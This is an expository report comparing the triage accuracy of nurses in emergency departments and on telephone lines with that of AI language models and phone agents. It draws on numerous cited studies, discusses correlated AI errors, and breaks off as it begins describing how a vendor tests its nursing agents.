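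The overall undertriage rate of 3.3% understates how often nurses undertriage seriously ill patients, because it is a share of all visits and most people who visit an emergency department are not seriously ill. The study's figures imply that about 165,000 visits, or 3%, involved a lifesaving or other critical treatment. Nurses correctly rated the patient level 1 or 2 in 65.9% of those visits. In the other 34.1%, around 56,000 visits or about 1% of the total, they rated the patient level 3 or lower.

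A nurse who rated every patient level 3 without assessing anyone would miss every seriously ill patient. But under the study's rules, she would have undertriaged only the 3% who needed critical treatment, so her undertriage rate would be slightly lower than the actual 3.3%.

Nurses undertriaged 60.9% of the very sickest patients, those who had a lifesaving treatment within an hour. Most of these undertriaged patients got level 2, which still put them near the front of the queue. More alarmingly, nurses rated 14.1% of this group, about 4,000 patients, level 3 or lower. Sax and colleagues give examples of serious misses, such as patients in septic shock rated level 3 and patients rated level 4 who had strokes that needed clot-dissolving drugs.

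After adjustment for age, illness, vital signs and other factors, Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage than white patients and a 4.6% higher risk of overtriage. The risk of undertriage was 41% higher for Black men than for white women. Younger patients and people from poorer neighbourhoods also had more errors in both directions, which suggests that nurses judged them less accurately rather than just taking them less seriously. Doctors may explain part of the overtriage gap, because when a doctor orders fewer tests for a patient, the nurse's rating looks too high. Undertriage also varied threefold between hospitals.

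A follow-up study, *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025), examined 5,929 patients with bleeding around the brain, a tear in the wall of the aorta or a severe type of heart attack. Nurses undertriaged 36.7% of them. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the study counted a heart-attack patient rated level 2 as undertriaged if he was taken within an hour to the room where doctors reopen arteries, even though this meant he was treated promptly.

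Undertriaged patients with a torn aorta waited 8.9 minutes longer for a doctor to order a scan than correctly triaged patients did, and spent about an hour longer in the emergency department before moving on to definitive care. For patients with bleeding around the brain, the scan order came only 2.4 minutes later. Undertriaged heart attack patients had no meaningful delay, probably because nurses at all 21 hospitals follow a protocol for getting a rapid electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, whatever the triage rating. Neither study measured whether mis-triage led to more deaths or disability.

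### Children

Nurses' ratings were much less accurate for children. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024) covers the same 21 hospitals over the same years. Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) studied behavioural health visits by children aged 5 to 17 at 15 emergency departments, according to *mistriaging of pediatric mental health conditions with ESI*, a summary on the emergency-medicine teaching site ALiEM.

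| Patients | Visits | Correct | Overtriaged | Undertriaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults at Kaiser | 5.3 million | 67.8% | 28.9% | 3.3% |
| Children at Kaiser | 1.0 million | 34.1% | 58.5% | 7.4% |
| Children with behavioural health problems | 74,564 | 34% | 57% | 8.5% |

In the Kaiser study, undertriage was more common among boys, children aged six and over, children with other illnesses, and Asian, Black and Hispanic children.

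Many of the overtriage errors reported in behavioural health were probably sound decisions. Nurses rated 83.5% of the children in this group level 2, and a level 2 rating counted as overtriage if the child was alert, had stable vital signs, was not in severe pain and received no emergency medicine. A quiet 14-year-old who has said she wants to kill herself could meet all of those conditions. Level 2 exists for high-risk situations, and her vital signs would not show the risk that she will harm herself or walk out. The undertriage figure is harder to dismiss. The odds of undertriage were 46% higher for Hispanic children than for non-Hispanic white children, and 31% higher for children whose families preferred Spanish than for those from English-speaking families.

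### Triage by telephone

A nurse on the phone cannot see whether a caller is grey and sweating, and knows the caller's vital signs only if the caller can measure them. Most calls are not emergencies. *Factors affecting communication during telephone triage in medical call centres* reports that about half the calls nurses and doctors take in these centres need only self-care advice. As in the emergency department, the error rate across all calls can therefore be low even if nurses often mis-triage the dangerous ones.

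Nurses do fairly well on ordinary calls. Graversen, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage conducted by general practitioners*, had doctors assess recordings of 1,294 real calls to Danish out-of-hours services. Nurses, who used decision-support software, undertriaged 3.7% of their callers to a clinically relevant degree, compared with 7.3% for general practitioners (GPs), who had no such software. Nurses overtriaged 9.1% and GPs 4.3%. The study can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of the profession, and only one doctor assessed each call.

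Sexton, Grimley and colleagues judged 98,946 calls in England by whether patients needed a hospital in the next 24 hours, and found potential undertriage by clinicians in 1.7% (*Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, 2025).

The measured error rate also depends on who judges the calls. In Schmitz-Grosz, Sommer-Meyer and colleagues (2025), *Ease pediatric emergency department crowding in Switzerland with high-quality telephone triage*, hospital staff who saw 556 children after a call thought the phone line had undertriaged 8.1% of them. When telemedicine specialists listened to the recordings, the figure fell to 3.8%. This supports the idea that some errors are visible only in hindsight. But the specialists reviewed only the cases the hospital had marked as wrong, so their review could only lower the rate, and some of the researchers worked for the company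 that runs the line.

#### Callers with a hidden problem

*Quality of clinical aspects of call handling at Dutch out of hours centres* (Derkx, Rethans and colleagues, 2008) describes the most revealing test, in which actors posing as patients made 357 calls to 17 centres. None of the centres noticed that the callers were actors. Not all the people who answered were nurses.

Six of the seven cases came in pairs that differed in a single fact, which the caller revealed only if asked. For example, a mother rings to ask whether to give paracetamol to her five-year-old, who has vomited. In one version nothing else is wrong. In the other, when asked about head injuries, she remembers that he fell that afternoon and has a swelling on the back of his head, so a doctor should see him that evening.

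Call handlers asked on average 21% of the questions that a panel of GPs considered obligatory. They reached the right outcome in 58% of calls and underestimated the urgency in 41%. The 58% is barely better than the 57% a call handler would have scored by telling everyone to stay at home, which was the right advice in four of the seven cases. Of the 153 callers who needed to come in that evening, only 17 were told to, and for seven of those the researchers could find no clinical reason for the advice.

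None of the cases was an immediate emergency, and the study is old. But a more recent study of real callers, the closest to the heart-failure call, is not much more encouraging. *Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath* (Spek, Venekamp and colleagues, 2024) followed up 1,833 adults who phoned two Dutch centres about breathlessness during the Covid-19 pandemic. One in six had a life-threatening problem.

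At these centres the nurse chooses a main complaint and answers about five questions in a software tool, which assigns an urgency level that she or a supervising GP can change. The tool gave a high urgency to 56% of callers with a life-threatening problem, and this fell to 54% after the nurses and GPs made their changes. Most of the callers they missed still got a level that allows up to three hours for a response, which is far better than being told to stay at home. But a caller with a low final urgency had a 12% chance of having a life-threatening problem.

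The tool also rated 17 of the 47 callers with acute heart failure as low urgency. Swollen ankles are a classic sign of heart failure, but they came up in only 95 of the 1,833 calls.

### How the errors happen

Malpractice claims show what goes wrong in the worst cases. *Malpractice claimed calls within the Swedish Healthcare Direct* (Björkman, Engström and colleagues, 2021) analysed all 68 claims over 16 years against Sweden's national nurse line, which takes about five million calls a year. The patient died in 23 of the cases. The table gives the main causes, and a case could have more than one.

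| Cause that investigators gave | 2003–2010 (33 cases) | 2011–2018 (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse did not follow or use the decision-support software | 7 | 18 |
| Nurse asked too few questions | 10 | 7 |
| Nurse did not listen to the caller | 12 | 1 |
| Nurse settled on the most probable diagnosis | 8 | 7 |
| High workload | 6 | 6 |
| Nurse did not reconsider an earlier diagnosis | 3 | 3 |

The shift from not listening to not using the software may partly reflect a change in who investigates. A national authority investigated these cases until a new law took effect in 2011, and the health care provider has investigated them since. As the nurse's employer, the provider may be more comfortable concluding that she ignored its software than that it gave her too little time to listen. Because so few errors lead to a claim, the table offers some evidence about the causes of errors but none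 about how common they are.

Of the ways nurses go wrong in triage, incomplete questioning has the best evidence. It appears in the Swedish claims and in the Dutch test calls. Graversen and colleagues' assessors rated nurses as poor at asking the essential questions in 28% of calls, and at asking about medical history and medicines in 40% of the calls where these were relevant. The choice of questions matters as well as the number. Derkx and colleagues found that call handlers often asked people with nosebleeds about allergies or high blood pressure, which might explain a nosebleed but don't show how urgent it is, and often didn't ask how much blood the caller had lost.

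Nurses also miss available cues. In the Kaiser study of adults, patients taking insulin or a related type of diabetes drug had a 30% higher risk of undertriage. Many patients rated level 3 later needed intravenous concentrated sugar to treat dangerously low blood sugar. The prescription was often in the record, but a nurse who has two minutes and other patients waiting may not check it.

In telephone triage, an important cue can be a sound, such as laboured breathing. *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description* (Gamst-Jensen, Lippert and Egerod, 2017) examined recorded calls to Copenhagen's medical helpline from people who soon afterwards needed an ambulance and a hospital bed. One elderly woman had severe stomach pain and was audibly struggling to breathe. The call handler told her to take two paracetamol and rest, because it was "probably just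 a stomach infection". When she later called for an ambulance, the dispatcher treated the case as chest pain.

That call is also an example of anchoring, in which a person settles on an early explanation and then discounts whatever doesn't fit. Callers can encourage anchoring by suggesting a cause, as did a man with severe stomach pain who said he might be constipated or have eaten too much. The hospital found a gallstone. The software can also encourage it, because Sweden's tool requires the nurse to enter one main symptom, and the Dutch tool makes her choose from 56 complaints before it offers any questions. If she chooses "stomach pain" for a patient with a heart attack, she can answer every later question correctly and still get the wrong result.

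Evidence that nurses fail to act on abnormal vital signs is less direct. The Kaiser patients in septic shock who were triaged to level 3 probably had alarming readings, but Sax and colleagues do not report what the nurse saw. Graversen and colleagues found that nurses poorly handled possible signs of a life-threatening problem in 37% of the calls that contained them, but those signs included what callers described as well as anything they had measured.

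The findings on language barriers conflict. Undertriage was more common among Spanish-speaking families in the behavioural health study, but Kaiser's adult patients whose main language was not English had a slightly lower risk than English speakers. Perhaps nurses are more cautious when they know they may have misunderstood. There is little evidence on language barriers in phone triage because the best studies of recorded calls, by Graversen and colleagues and by Spek and colleagues, excluded the callers at greatest risk of a misunderstanding, those who could speak neither the local language nor English.

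Crowding is a plausible cause of mis-triage, but these studies measure it only roughly. A nurse quoted in Kaiser Permanente's *Widely used triage method overestimates severity* described deciding who gets a bed while looking at "a sea of other people presenting for care". Kaiser's nurses made more errors outside office hours, and Sexton and colleagues found more potential undertriage after midnight and in calls shorter than five minutes. A short call may mean that the nurse was under pressure or that she decided too soon.

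Finally, a nurse may fail to reassess a patient who calls again. In nearly half of the Swedish cases, the patient or a relative had phoned more than once. In Copenhagen, a husband called three times about his 75-year-old wife's stomach pain before anyone discovered she was having a heart attack. A second call about the same problem is a warning sign, because it usually means the first advice didn't work. But a nurse who reads a colleague's note before listening to the caller may repeat the colleague's mistake.

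### Why nurses overtriage, and what it costs

Nurses have good reason to overtriage. A caller who is sent in and turns out to be fine loses an evening, but if a nurse tells a caller with a torn aorta to stay home, he may die, and she may have to explain her decision to the nursing board.

Suppose that missing an emergency is 20 times as bad as a needless visit, and let *p* be the chance that a caller has an emergency. The nurse should send the caller in when 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is when *p* exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. At that threshold, the nurse would be right to send in 21 callers even though 20 of them didn't need to go. By the same reasoning, a low rating for Spek and colleagues' callers, who had a 12% chance of a life-threatening problem, makes sense only if a miss is less than about seven times as bad as a false alarm, which few patients would accept.

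But overtriage can do more harm when beds are scarce, because a patient who doesn't need the last free bed delays someone who might. Brooks, in *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*, reports concerns that overtriage slows care for sicker patients and may lead doctors to order more tests and admit more people. In the Kaiser study of adults, nurses rated half of the patients with minor needs level 3 or more urgent, when many could have gone to a faster stream for simple cases. Most of this overtriage was mild, though. Only about a quarter of the overtriaged visits involved a patient rated level 2 or 3 who needed no resources.

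Much of the difference between professions reflects caution rather than skill. Danish nurses undertriaged less than GPs and overtriaged more, and *Factors associated with undertriage and overtriage in telephone triage* (2023) found the same pattern in high-risk calls. On the Swiss children's line, nurses were less cautious than doctors who were not paediatricians. The hospitals judged that the nurses had undertriaged 12.4% of the children and overtriaged 8.3%, compared with 3.4% and 18.6% for those doctors. An undertriage rate alone therefore cannot show who is better at triage.

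Cautious triage can still be unsafe. The Dutch protocol for chest pain had a false-positive rate of 83% and still underestimated the urgency for 27% of patients with a life-threatening problem, according to a regional evaluation cited in *Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score*. The citing paper found that two short scoring systems would have sent fewer people in unnecessarily while missing about as many major events.

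Nurses could also learn from their mistakes if they heard about them. Jeremiah Hinson, an emergency doctor at Johns Hopkins, told Brooks that triage staff make the same kind of quick decision repeatedly but very rarely find out what happened to the patient. A nurse might not hear, for example, that a patient she rated level 4 went to intensive care, and so would have no reason to rate a similar patient differently.

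The ECG protocol at the Kaiser hospitals avoids much of the dilemma because a prompt, cheap test makes the first guess matter less. Asking every heart-failure patient on the phone about swollen ankles and how they slept would work in much the same way. The questions take less than a minute, and the nurse doesn't have to already suspect a problem to ask them.

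## How AI systems err in triage

Engineers can program an AI agent to ask every heart-failure patient how she slept, and it will ask the four-hundredth patient as reliably as the first, but it must also interpret the answer correctly. Its measured accuracy depends heavily on how researchers test it, and most tests are easier than triaging a patient by phone.

The usual test gives a language model a finished case description and has it pick a level of urgency. Someone has already asked the questions, decided which answers matter and written them down clearly. Other tests provide the facts in stages, so the model has to identify what is missing and request it. In a few, members of the public describe a problem in their own words and decide what to do about the advice.

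### Reading a finished case

The most widely reported result concerns ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting to care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, which gave 960 responses. Three physicians set the correct answers on a four-level scale, from monitoring at home to going to an emergency department immediately.

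In cases with a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health was most accurate when the urgency was intermediate. It was right in 93% of responses to semi-urgent cases and 77% of responses to urgent ones, but in only 35% of responses to patients who could have stayed at home and 48% of responses to emergencies. In the other 52% of emergency responses (33 of 64), it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

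The 52% comes from two cases, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The asthma patient was a 36-year-old man who was still wheezing after using his inhaler four times. ChatGPT Health noted that his carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of trouble, but discounted this partly because he could still speak in full sentences. In a separate set of textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis, it made no undertriage errors in 128 responses.

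Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 case descriptions to six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original wording and answer format, the models chose an acceptable triage level 82% of the time. On the emergencies, their undertriage rate depended on the wording of the case and the format of the answer.

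| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies undertriaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter from A to D, with explanation and confidence score | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 20.8% |

Every free-text answer that counted as a miss told the patient to get seen the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, a typical answer told the patient to check blood sugar and ketones now, and to go to an emergency department if they were high or the patient couldn't check. The scoring treated this as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A physician who reviewed some of the answers also disagreed with the original study's judgment that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department.

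The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often AI misses emergencies, but these results don't show that the models are safe for phone work. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient still had to check or report. An agent that gives such advice and ends the call leaves the triage decision to the patient.

#### Real patients' records

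*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on real cases, which are less tidy than invented ones. It used the records of 39,375 visits to a Greek emergency department between June 2024 and July 2025. Doctors had rated each patient on the ESI on arrival, and the models rated the same patients from their age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs.

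The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The best model, DeepSeek v3.1, scored 0.467, and the worst, GPT-5 in its "Instant" mode, scored 0.176. On average the models overtriaged, but when predicting hospital admissions, GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom doctors admitted.

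The doctors' ratings are an imperfect standard, since a model that disagrees with a doctor may be right. The doctors could also see the patients, while the models had only the notes. On the other hand, the researchers dropped any case in which a model's answer was unusable, such as a referral to a clinic that doesn't exist. This removed 9.6% of the patients for DeepSeek, which had the best score in the study, though a hospital would still have had to triage them.

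Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 models that give a probability for each triage category instead of writing text. The best model triaged 72.1% of 233 invented cases correctly, but agreed with an existing triage algorithm in only 56.1% of 10,000 real ones. The two figures use different standards, so the gap is only weak evidence that it does worse on real cases.

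#### Comparisons with nurses and newer models

Whether AI triages more accurately than nurses can depend on which model a hospital buys. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, a study of about 1,500 children in March and April 2025, ChatGPT 4o's ratings matched physicians' in 76.1% of cases, nurses' in 53.1% and Grok 3's in 47.0%. Nurses at Kaiser were also much less accurate when rating children than when rating adults, so software may help most in triaging children. But Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, found that GPT-5-mini picked the sicker of two children from their notes only 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

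Newer models do fairly well on written cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, tested three of them on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged in 4.7% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. As with nurses, the rates were higher in high-risk cases, at 8%, 16% and 22%. Companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

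*The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, also from November 2026, tested ChatGPT, Google Gemini and OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, on written cases like those cancer patients bring to a nurse line. All three recognised every case in the most urgent category. They were 70% to 80% accurate overall, and most of their mistakes were overtriage.

Accuracy figures also depend on the mix of cases. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* tested six models on 50 cases, half of which needed an emergency department immediately. The models averaged 89% accuracy, but a program that sent every patient to the emergency department would have scored 50%. A nurse line gets a far smaller share of emergencies. Most of its work is distinguishing patients who need a routine appointment from those who can wait at home, and the models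 were weakest at this.

General-purpose models may not be the best that a vendor can offer. In *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned the exact ESI level in 62.7% of cases and an acceptable level in 82.5%, counting some overtriage as acceptable. A much smaller model trained for the task assigned the exact level more often.

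### When the facts come out in stages

Patients on the phone rarely mention the most important fact first. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) contains 500 cases, adapted from existing consultations and patient messages, in which the patient reveals the facts in up to three steps. At each step the model should either ask for missing information, suggest self-care, recommend an ordinary appointment or recommend urgent care. The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 123 of the cases.

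With a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on what to do, the models were right 73.9% of the time on average once the patient had revealed everything. They were right 58.4% of the time across all steps, and they got every step right in 34.9% of cases. These three figures come from half of the test cases. When the right response was to ask a question, the models did so only 33.5% of the time with the instruction and 19% without it. Most often they recommended an ordinary appointment instead.

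In one example, a user wrote only that he felt dizzy and wanted to know what to do. GPT-5.5 told him to sit down, listed more than a dozen symptoms for which he should call an ambulance, went through the common causes, and only then asked what the dizziness felt like. A person can skim such an answer on a screen, but it would be close to useless if read aloud to a dizzy patient on the phone.

Differences between models, like those between nurses and GPs, partly reflect how cautious each is. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 9.8% of the situations that called for it, but recommended professional care in 56.9% of those where self-care or a question was the right answer. The tested version of Gemini Pro made the first error more often and the second less often, at 37.3% and 14.6%.

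The correct answers in CARE-Bench are less reliable than those in the ChatGPT Health study. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and graded the responses, while a doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee checked the doubtful cases. The patient's next message was the same whatever the model asked, so CARE-Bench measures whether a model asks a question when it should, but not whether the question is a good one.

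*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Kanhere and Narasimhan, 2026) tested six models on growing portions of nurse-patient conversations, asking for an ESI level at five points. The best model reached a weighted kappa of 0.295, compared with 0.887 to 0.929 for three clinicians on the same conversations. The models picked up relevant details from later in the conversations but failed to use them to revise their ratings, which clustered in the middle of the scale. A language model wrote 425 of the 475 conversations, so the exact scores may not carry over to real patients, but the gap is very large.

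#### Real conversations

*Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested the models on 1,057 recorded conversations between triage nurses and patients at three South Korean hospitals. The models judged from the transcript alone whether each patient was urgent, and the researchers compared their answers with the nurse's rating. The study excluded the most critically ill patients because asking them for consent could have delayed treatment.

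Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate, at 73.8%, but it missed 32% of the urgent patients. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed only 9% of them, but it also rated 77% of the non-urgent patients urgent. Its accuracy was 72%, the same as if it had rated every patient urgent, because 72% of the patients were. Adding examples and an instruction to avoid undertriage raised most models' scores, so how readily a model rates patients urgent can depend on its developer's prompt.

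Even this test left out part of triage, because nurses had led the conversations and chosen the questions. The models only had to interpret the answers, whereas an agent on the phone also has to decide what to ask.

An agent could instead leave the harder decisions to a nurse. Within a 5% error margin, Bontrup's best model could decide whether a case was an emergency for about half of users. For the other half, it would have to keep asking questions or pass the patient to someone else. This design is more credible than an agent that decides every case, but it saves less of the nurses' time.

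### When a patient acts on the advice

The best evidence on what people do with AI advice comes from an Oxford-led randomised study of 1,298 British adults between August and October 2024. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked each participant to imagine being the patient in a medical scenario and choose one of five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ for help. The rest used whatever they normally would at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

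When researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, they chose the right response 56.3% of the time on average and named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants using the same models chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time and named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. These participants were no better at choosing a response than those without a chatbot, and worse at identifying the condition.

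Information got lost in both directions between participants and models. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 participants had left out important facts in their first message. Only seven of them mentioned more symptoms later. The models named a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but many participants did not include it in their final answer.

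The researchers also repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients chose the right response 57.3% of the time, about as often as the models did alone, so the loss seen with real people disappeared. A scenario's score with simulated patients also only weakly predicted its score with real people. A vendor that tests its agent only on simulated callers could therefore miss the problem.

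The three models are now old, and newer ones probably produce better questions. But more medical knowledge would not have helped much here, because the models could already identify the condition almost every time. Participants also tended to underestimate how serious their scenario was, with or without a chatbot.

For the heart-failure call, this is a reason to have the agent itself transfer a patient with worrying symptoms. If it only advises her to ring the clinic, she has to understand the advice, believe it and act on it, and some patients will not.

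### Triage software that nurses use

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, 2026) describes a tool that three American emergency departments introduced between May 2021 and April 2023. The tool uses machine learning, or patterns learned from past cases, to estimate a patient's chances of critical care, emergency surgery and admission. It bases these estimates on the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and known medical problems. Within seconds, the nurse sees a recommended triage level from 1 to 5 and the reasons for it, and can choose a different level. The tool is not a language model and never talks to patients.

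Levin compares about 170,000 visits in the 180 days before and after each department adopted the tool. The share of patients rated level 4 or 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, so more patients could go to a faster stream for simple cases. The median visit was 19 minutes shorter after adoption, and Levin attributes about 16 of those minutes to the tool.

A rise in low ratings would be dangerous if it included sicker patients. *What if AI ran ER triage?*, a press account of the original study by Taylor and colleagues, reports that nurses with the tool also became better at recognising patients who needed critical interventions such as surgery or intensive care. This suggests the tool made their ratings more accurate for both sicker and less sick patients. However, other things may have changed over the same period, and Levin works for Danaher, the company behind the tool. Taylor and colleagues also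 warn that the nurses who agreed with the tool most often may simply have been better at triage.

Combining a nurse's judgment with a program's may not always help. In a 2025 study by Nover and colleagues, summarised by the medical reference service epocrates, nurses at triage predicted which patients would need admission. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and a machine-learning model 85.4%, and adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve on the model alone. But predicting admission is only part of triage, since a patient with a severe allergic reaction may need treatment within minutes and still go home that evening.

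*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of digital triage and modelled the possible effects of AI support on 10,000 emergency visits. It projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms. Even the worst combination, ten extra false alarms for each patient caught, would be worthwhile if a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless escalation. But these are projections, and the review found too little evidence on how the models perform at the cut-offs a hospital would use.

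A hospital can learn little about phone agents from this evidence, because the tool worked from measured vital signs and a nurse was looking at the patient.

### How AI errors compare with nurses' errors

AI systems share several of nurses' weaknesses and add some of their own.

| Source of error | Nurses | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Too few questions | Common in studies of calls | Common when the model chooses the questions; a fixed list largely prevents it |
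| Fixing on an early explanation | Yes | Yes |
| Someone plays down the symptoms | Yes | Yes, mainly in borderline cases |
| Bias against some patients | Yes | Yes in some tests, no clear effect in others |
| Tiredness or a crowded waiting room | Probably | No |
| Invented facts | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Small changes in wording | Probably a smaller effect | Can reverse the advice |
| Misheard speech | Yes, but a nurse often notices | Yes, and the system may carry on regardless |

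In the ChatGPT Health study, when family or friends offered reassurance, the share of borderline cases whose rating changed rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. Just over half of the changes were towards less urgent care, though most stayed within what the physicians considered acceptable. Lee and colleagues found that models also undertriaged patients who described their symptoms in mild terms, as many heart-failure patients do. A patient who says she is "a bit puffy, but my daughter says it's the heat" is both describing her symptom mildly and repeating a relative's reassurance, and either could lead the agent to end the call.

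Some words have the opposite effect and lead models to overtriage. Lee and colleagues looked at the cases that the three best models all overtriaged, and half were minor injuries in which somebody had mentioned pain or bleeding. Experienced nurses hear these words all day and know that even minor cuts usually bleed.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or sex, but their study was too small to rule one out. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports a larger experiment at UT Southwestern Medical Center. The researchers used real emergency records to pair patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse, and asked AI models which patient to see first. In 221,556 tests, changing one stigmatising detail in the record moved some of the high-risk patients down the queue. A nurse may hold the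 same prejudice, but an agent connected to the full record will read every such label, including any that a busy nurse would never have opened the chart to find.

Invented facts are a newer problem. The researchers in the Greek study could easily catch the non-existent clinics because they had a list of the real ones, but mistakes in conversation are harder to catch. In one conversation from Bean and colleagues' study, a model recommended an incomplete American phone number and Australia's emergency number, though the participants all lived in Britain.

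Small differences in wording can change a model's advice even when they have no medical significance. In a study by Bean and colleagues, two participants sent very similar messages about a sudden, severe headache caused by bleeding around the brain. One response correctly recommended emergency care, while the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

An irrelevant fact that would not reassure a competent nurse can have the same effect. Ramaswamy and colleagues described a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a link to a crisis line in all 16 responses when the description contained no test results, but in none of the 16 when it included normal blood tests, among them a thyroid test.

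Speech recognition adds errors before the model starts to reason. Lee and colleagues cite a character error rate of about 5% for Whisper, a widely used speech-recognition program, on recordings from emergency departments. Most of these errors are harmless, but one that turns "fifteen" into "fifty", or drops the "not" from "I'm not sleeping flat", can change how urgent the case appears. Lee and colleagues' own accuracy figures do not reflect these errors, because professional transcribers prepared the text.

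AI agents do avoid some human errors, because they don't get tired after midnight or hurry when the waiting room is full. If an agent has access to the medication list, it can also check whether each patient takes insulin, which Kaiser's nurses often seem to have overlooked.

### The same mistake on every call

Even if an agent makes fewer errors than nurses on average, its errors are more likely to be correlated. Nurses differ in training, experience and habits, so when one misses a sign, another may well catch it. Every copy of an agent has the same instructions and underlying model, so all the copies share the same faults.

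Suppose 1,000 patients in danger receive a call. If nurses miss 10% of them, and each miss is independent of the others, they will miss about 100 patients, and 95% of the time between roughly 80 and 120. Now suppose most versions of an agent miss 4%, but one version in 20 has a fault that makes it miss 44%. The average is 6% (0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 44%), which is lower than the nurses' 10%. But a hospital that gets the faulty version will miss about 440 patients, more than four times as many as its nurses would have missed.

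A hospital might reasonably accept that risk if it could notice the fault quickly, but is unlikely to if the first sign is a rise in readmissions a month later, after the agent has made the same mistake at every hospital that uses it.

Correlated errors also affect some groups of patients more than others. An agent with an overall miss rate of 6% might miss 6% of every kind of patient, or it might miss nearly everyone who describes breathlessness in a certain way, such as by saying she "dozed in the recliner again". In the second case, the agent gives those patients almost no protection. If they share a dialect or a first language, its misses will be concentrated in one community.

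Calling back doesn't help these patients much, because an agent that misunderstood the patient's description on Monday will probably misunderstand it again on Wednesday. Two nurses who each miss a dangerous problem 10% of the time would both miss it only 1% of the time if their errors were independent. Their errors are not fully independent, since nurses use the same protocols and read each other's notes, and the Copenhagen husband had to call three times. But a second nurse may still hear something the first one missed.

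Using a second AI model to check the first helps less than it might seem to, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kanhere and Narasimhan found that their six models agreed with one another more than with the correct answers. In Lee and colleagues' study, the three best models came from two companies, and all three undertriaged the same 36 patients. Based on their individual miss rates, all three would have missed only about four of the urgent patients if their errors had been unrelated. Some of the 36 may have been mix-ups between the two less urgent levels, and the nurse's rating was probably wrong in three, but the gap is too wide for these cases to explain all of it.

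The reason is partly that the models were all missing the same information. Twelve of the 36 patients had been referred by a clinic or another hospital. The nurses knew this, but it was not in the transcripts. Adding more models to read the same transcript would not have solved the problem, but a phone call to the referring clinic might have.

Once someone notices such an error, the vendor can correct it for all later calls. But the vendor then has to retest the whole agent, because fixing the model's response to one phrase can alter how it responds to others.

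## How AI nursing agents are tested

Testing an agent that holds a ten-minute phone call takes much more work than testing a language model on written cases, because somebody has to talk to it. Hippocratic AI, a Californian company whose agents phone patients for hospitals and insurers, has published the most detailed record of such tests. The tests were not independent, since the company's staff designed, ran and reported all of them, and the company recruited the testers.

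The company's system, Polaris, uses one language model to talk to the patient and specialist models to check particular matters, such as drug doses, laboratory results and symptoms. Each time the patient speaks, one specialist model looks for a symptom that might need a nurse. If it finds one, the conversing model asks a set of follow-up questions, and another model decides whether to transfer the call. A patient whose neck hurts should get the follow-up questions, but one who complains that his job is "a pain in the neck" should continue the call without them. A useful test has to cover every stage, since the system can miss the symptom, ask too little about it or misjudge the answers.

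### Nurses playing patients

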